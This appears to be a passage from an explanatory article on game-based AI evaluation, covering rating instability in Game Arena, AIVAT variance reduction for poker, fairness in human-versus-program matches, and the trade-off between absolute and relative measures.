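The overall rating also hides large differences between games. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by 63 points overall, which predicts a 59% win rate in their matches, but its lead in chess predicts 83%. Carbon also came last of all 39 models in one of the ten games. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating, although Sol won their poker series 118–82 and Opus 5 was better at most board games.

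Plomecka and colleagues keep the overall scale steady as new models arrive by holding the average rating of 15 unchanged models at about 165. Individual ratings can still change. GPT-5.5 led the first release with 311 points and now has 284, which could reflect new opponents as well as changes to the software that eight of the original models used.

The choice of matches can affect a rating too. In simulations, Plomecka and colleagues removed one model at a time and used their scheduling rule to add it back. The top three models were then rated 61 to 71 points below their published ratings. The simulated schedule gave them a larger share of close matches, and this changed their ratings because a single number can't capture how a model's strength varies across ten games, so it depends on which matches are used to calculate it.

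### How to need fewer hands of poker

Poker accounted for 72.5% of Game Arena's cost. Each poker match lasts 100 hands, but the overall rating counts it only as a win, draw or loss, regardless of how many chips were won. Counting the chips would make use of the size of each win or loss.

Luck can make results against opponents hard to interpret, even after many games. In 2015, the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. According to *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), it lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a huge margin by professional standards. (A big blind is a forced bet that players use as a unit.) Yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

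In Burch and colleagues' tests, the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. With that much variation, the random error in the average after 80,000 hands would be roughly 13 / √80,000, or 0.046 big blinds per hand. Claudico lost 0.09 big blinds per hand, only about twice that error. An evaluator who split the play into 100-hand matches and counted only who won each would need about 126,000 hands to be equally sure.

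Burch and colleagues' method, AIVAT, saves far more by removing luck from the chip count. Whenever the dealer turns over a card, it compares the estimated value of the player's position before and after. Suppose a lucky card raises a position's value from 10 chips, on average, to 60. AIVAT subtracts the 50 chips of luck, so if the player goes on to win 80 chips, the adjusted result is 30.

AIVAT makes the same kind of correction for random choices by any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. A good poker program might bluff with a certain hand 30% of the time, so whether it bluffs in a particular game is also luck. AIVAT also averages over the other cards the program could have held, given its bets, because the opponent couldn't see those cards and would have acted the same way.

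AIVAT's corrections average out to zero even if its value estimates are poor, so a player can't gain from them by changing how they play. Poor estimates only remove less of the luck. In two tests of a million hands each, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from about 26 chips per hand to about 8. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so an evaluator needs only about a tenth as many. At that rate, 8,000 hands could have given as clear a result as Claudico's 80,000.

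Researchers have since used AIVAT to evaluate poker programs such as DeepStack and Pluribus, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026). AIVAT also works for language models, whose exact strategies nobody knows, if they play an opponent whose strategy is known. *PokerSkill* (2026) used it to evaluate language models against GTO Wizard, a near-optimal poker program, and reports that 5,000 hands gave about the same precision as 150,000 hands without AIVAT.

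### Which humans, and on what terms?

A comparison with people also depends on who the people are. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviews several famous matches. Garry Kasparov beat an early version of the chess computer Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost to a later one 3½–2½ the next year. In 2018, OpenAI's Dota 2 program beat semi-professionals and then lost to professionals. The 2019 version that beat the world champions also won 99.4% of its competitive games against the public, but one team beat it ten times in a row.

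The terms of a match also matter. Canaan and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of fairness.

| Kind | A difference between programs and people |
|---|---|
| Input | AlphaStar could at first observe the whole StarCraft II map at once, while people must move the camera |
| Output | OpenAI's Dota 2 agents chose a target directly, while people need a mouse and keyboard |
| Experience | A program can play more games against itself than a person could in a lifetime |
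| Knowledge | Deep Blue could look up openings and endgames during play |
| Computing power | Deep Blue examined far more positions than a person can |
| Psychology | People get tired and afraid |
| Common sense | People know that coins are usually good and fire is usually bad |

Most of these differences favour the program, although people have the advantage of common sense. Evaluators can remove some of the differences. For a live match, DeepMind made AlphaStar move the camera as people do, and it lost to a professional it had beaten earlier. One match can't show whether the camera change was the reason.

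Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match would require a program that was essentially a flesh-and-blood human. Even matches between people don't meet this strict standard, since we consider a player better, not unfairly advantaged, for having studied more openings or staying calmer under pressure. Canaan and colleagues mainly worry that people treat a win in one game as proof of human-level intelligence, and the differences in the table are good reasons not to. But the match still shows whether a program can beat particular players under particular rules. Whether the program's advantages are unfair also depends on the purpose, since fast reactions that spoil a contest may be very useful in a machine that does a job.

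### Why use relative measures at all?

Volz and Naujoks' advice to prefer absolute measures is harder to follow in competitive games, because most of them have no natural absolute scale. A lap time means something by itself, but whether a chess move is good depends mainly on what the opponent can do in reply. Four in a Row is an exception because researchers have solved it, so an evaluator could count how often an agent makes a move that gives up a winning position. Researchers have solved chess only for endgames with a few pieces.

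A win rate against fixed opponents counts as absolute in Volz and Naujoks' scheme, but it reaches a ceiling when agents beat all of them, as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the built-in opponents in StarCraft II. StarSkirmish is still far from that ceiling, since the best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of its games against three of the strongest human-written programs. Once models win nearly all of those games, McPheeters will have to add stronger opponents, and the new win rates won't be comparable with the old ones.

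With a relative measure, the opponents improve along with the agents. Kelly gives this as an advantage of games in general, because the difficulty rises with the level of competition. A new model can always get a higher rating by beating the current leader, so the scale has no upper limit. The exception is a game that strong players nearly always draw, such as tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can't get a higher rating than a competent one.
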